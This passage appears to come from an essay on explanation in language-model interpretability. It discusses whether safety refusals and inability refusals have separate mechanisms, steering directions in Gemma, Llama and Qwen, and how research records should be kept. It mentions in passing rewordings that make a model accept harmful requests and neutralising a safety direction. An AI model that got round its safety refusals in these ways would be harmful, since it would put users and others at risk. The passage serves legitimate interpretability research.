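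Francken and colleagues accept that the reasoning is circular but argue that it is still useful, because researchers can return to a different task from the one they started with. For example, researchers have studied how the brain uses predictions to make sense of noisy images. One study of shapes made from lines suggested that predictions suppress the expected signal in early visual processing, while a study of illusory contours suggested that they sharpen it. A third study used striped patterns and sounds that indicated what to expect. Because this was a new test, it could have supported either account, and its results favoured sharpening.

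Williams and colleagues also recommend returning to behaviour to map unusual cases and the ways a model fails, because these can indicate a particular algorithm. Someone who thinks safety refusals and inability refusals have separate mechanisms should therefore make a new prediction and test it on requests she did not use to find the mechanisms. She might predict that a rewording which makes the model accept more harmful requests will not make it attempt more tasks beyond its abilities.

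The process can still settle too early. Francken and colleagues acknowledge that a science may arrive at tasks, categories and mechanisms that fit one another only because nobody has considered a better set. This could happen with refusal if researchers collected harmful requests, found a direction that controlled the model's response to them, and then defined refusal as whatever that direction controlled. The definition would exclude refusals for other reasons, even though nobody had shown that they were different.

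Finding several mechanisms behind a behaviour does not always require splitting its label. "A red target, or food, or a tickle" is a poor explanation of why the pigeon Sophie pecked on one occasion, but Blanchard considers a list like this a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. Likewise, a model's refusals in general may be adequately explained by saying that some requests are harmful, some are too vague and some are beyond its abilities, but someone who asks why it refused a particular request needs to know which of these applied.

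### Where the standards agree

Some of the disagreement is about how many cases an explanation should cover. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) treats level of organisation and scope of generalisation as separate dimensions of an explanation. A researcher can explain one token across thousands of prompts, or a refusal of a single prompt. Starting from tokens makes most sense when she wants to explain why a model wrote one particular reply, while splitting and merging behaviours by mechanism matters more when she wants to apply what she learns to new requests.

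The standards largely support distinguishing between refusing because a request is harmful and refusing because the model cannot do the task. The reply usually states the reason, so someone who starts from tokens can define the two as different sets of replies. Steering can change which reason Gemma gives, and neutralising the safety direction affects safety refusals much more than other refusals. The distinction also matters for changing the model, since better safety training may correct a mistaken judgement of harm but will not give the model an ability it lacks. The case for the distinction is weaker for Llama and Qwen, whose stated reasons followed the directions less closely.

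They also agree that researchers should keep a detailed record and merge outcomes afterwards. Researchers who save only a refusal rate cannot recover the replies it was calculated from. Eberhardt and colleagues' method starts from the most specific outcomes, Kinney and Watson's requires a value for each outcome before merging any, and splitting a label later requires going back to individual cases. For lies and other relational effects, the record must also include the question, the relevant facts and evidence of what the model knew. If Joad and colleagues had saved only whether Gemma refused, they could not have discovered that steering changed the reasons it gave.
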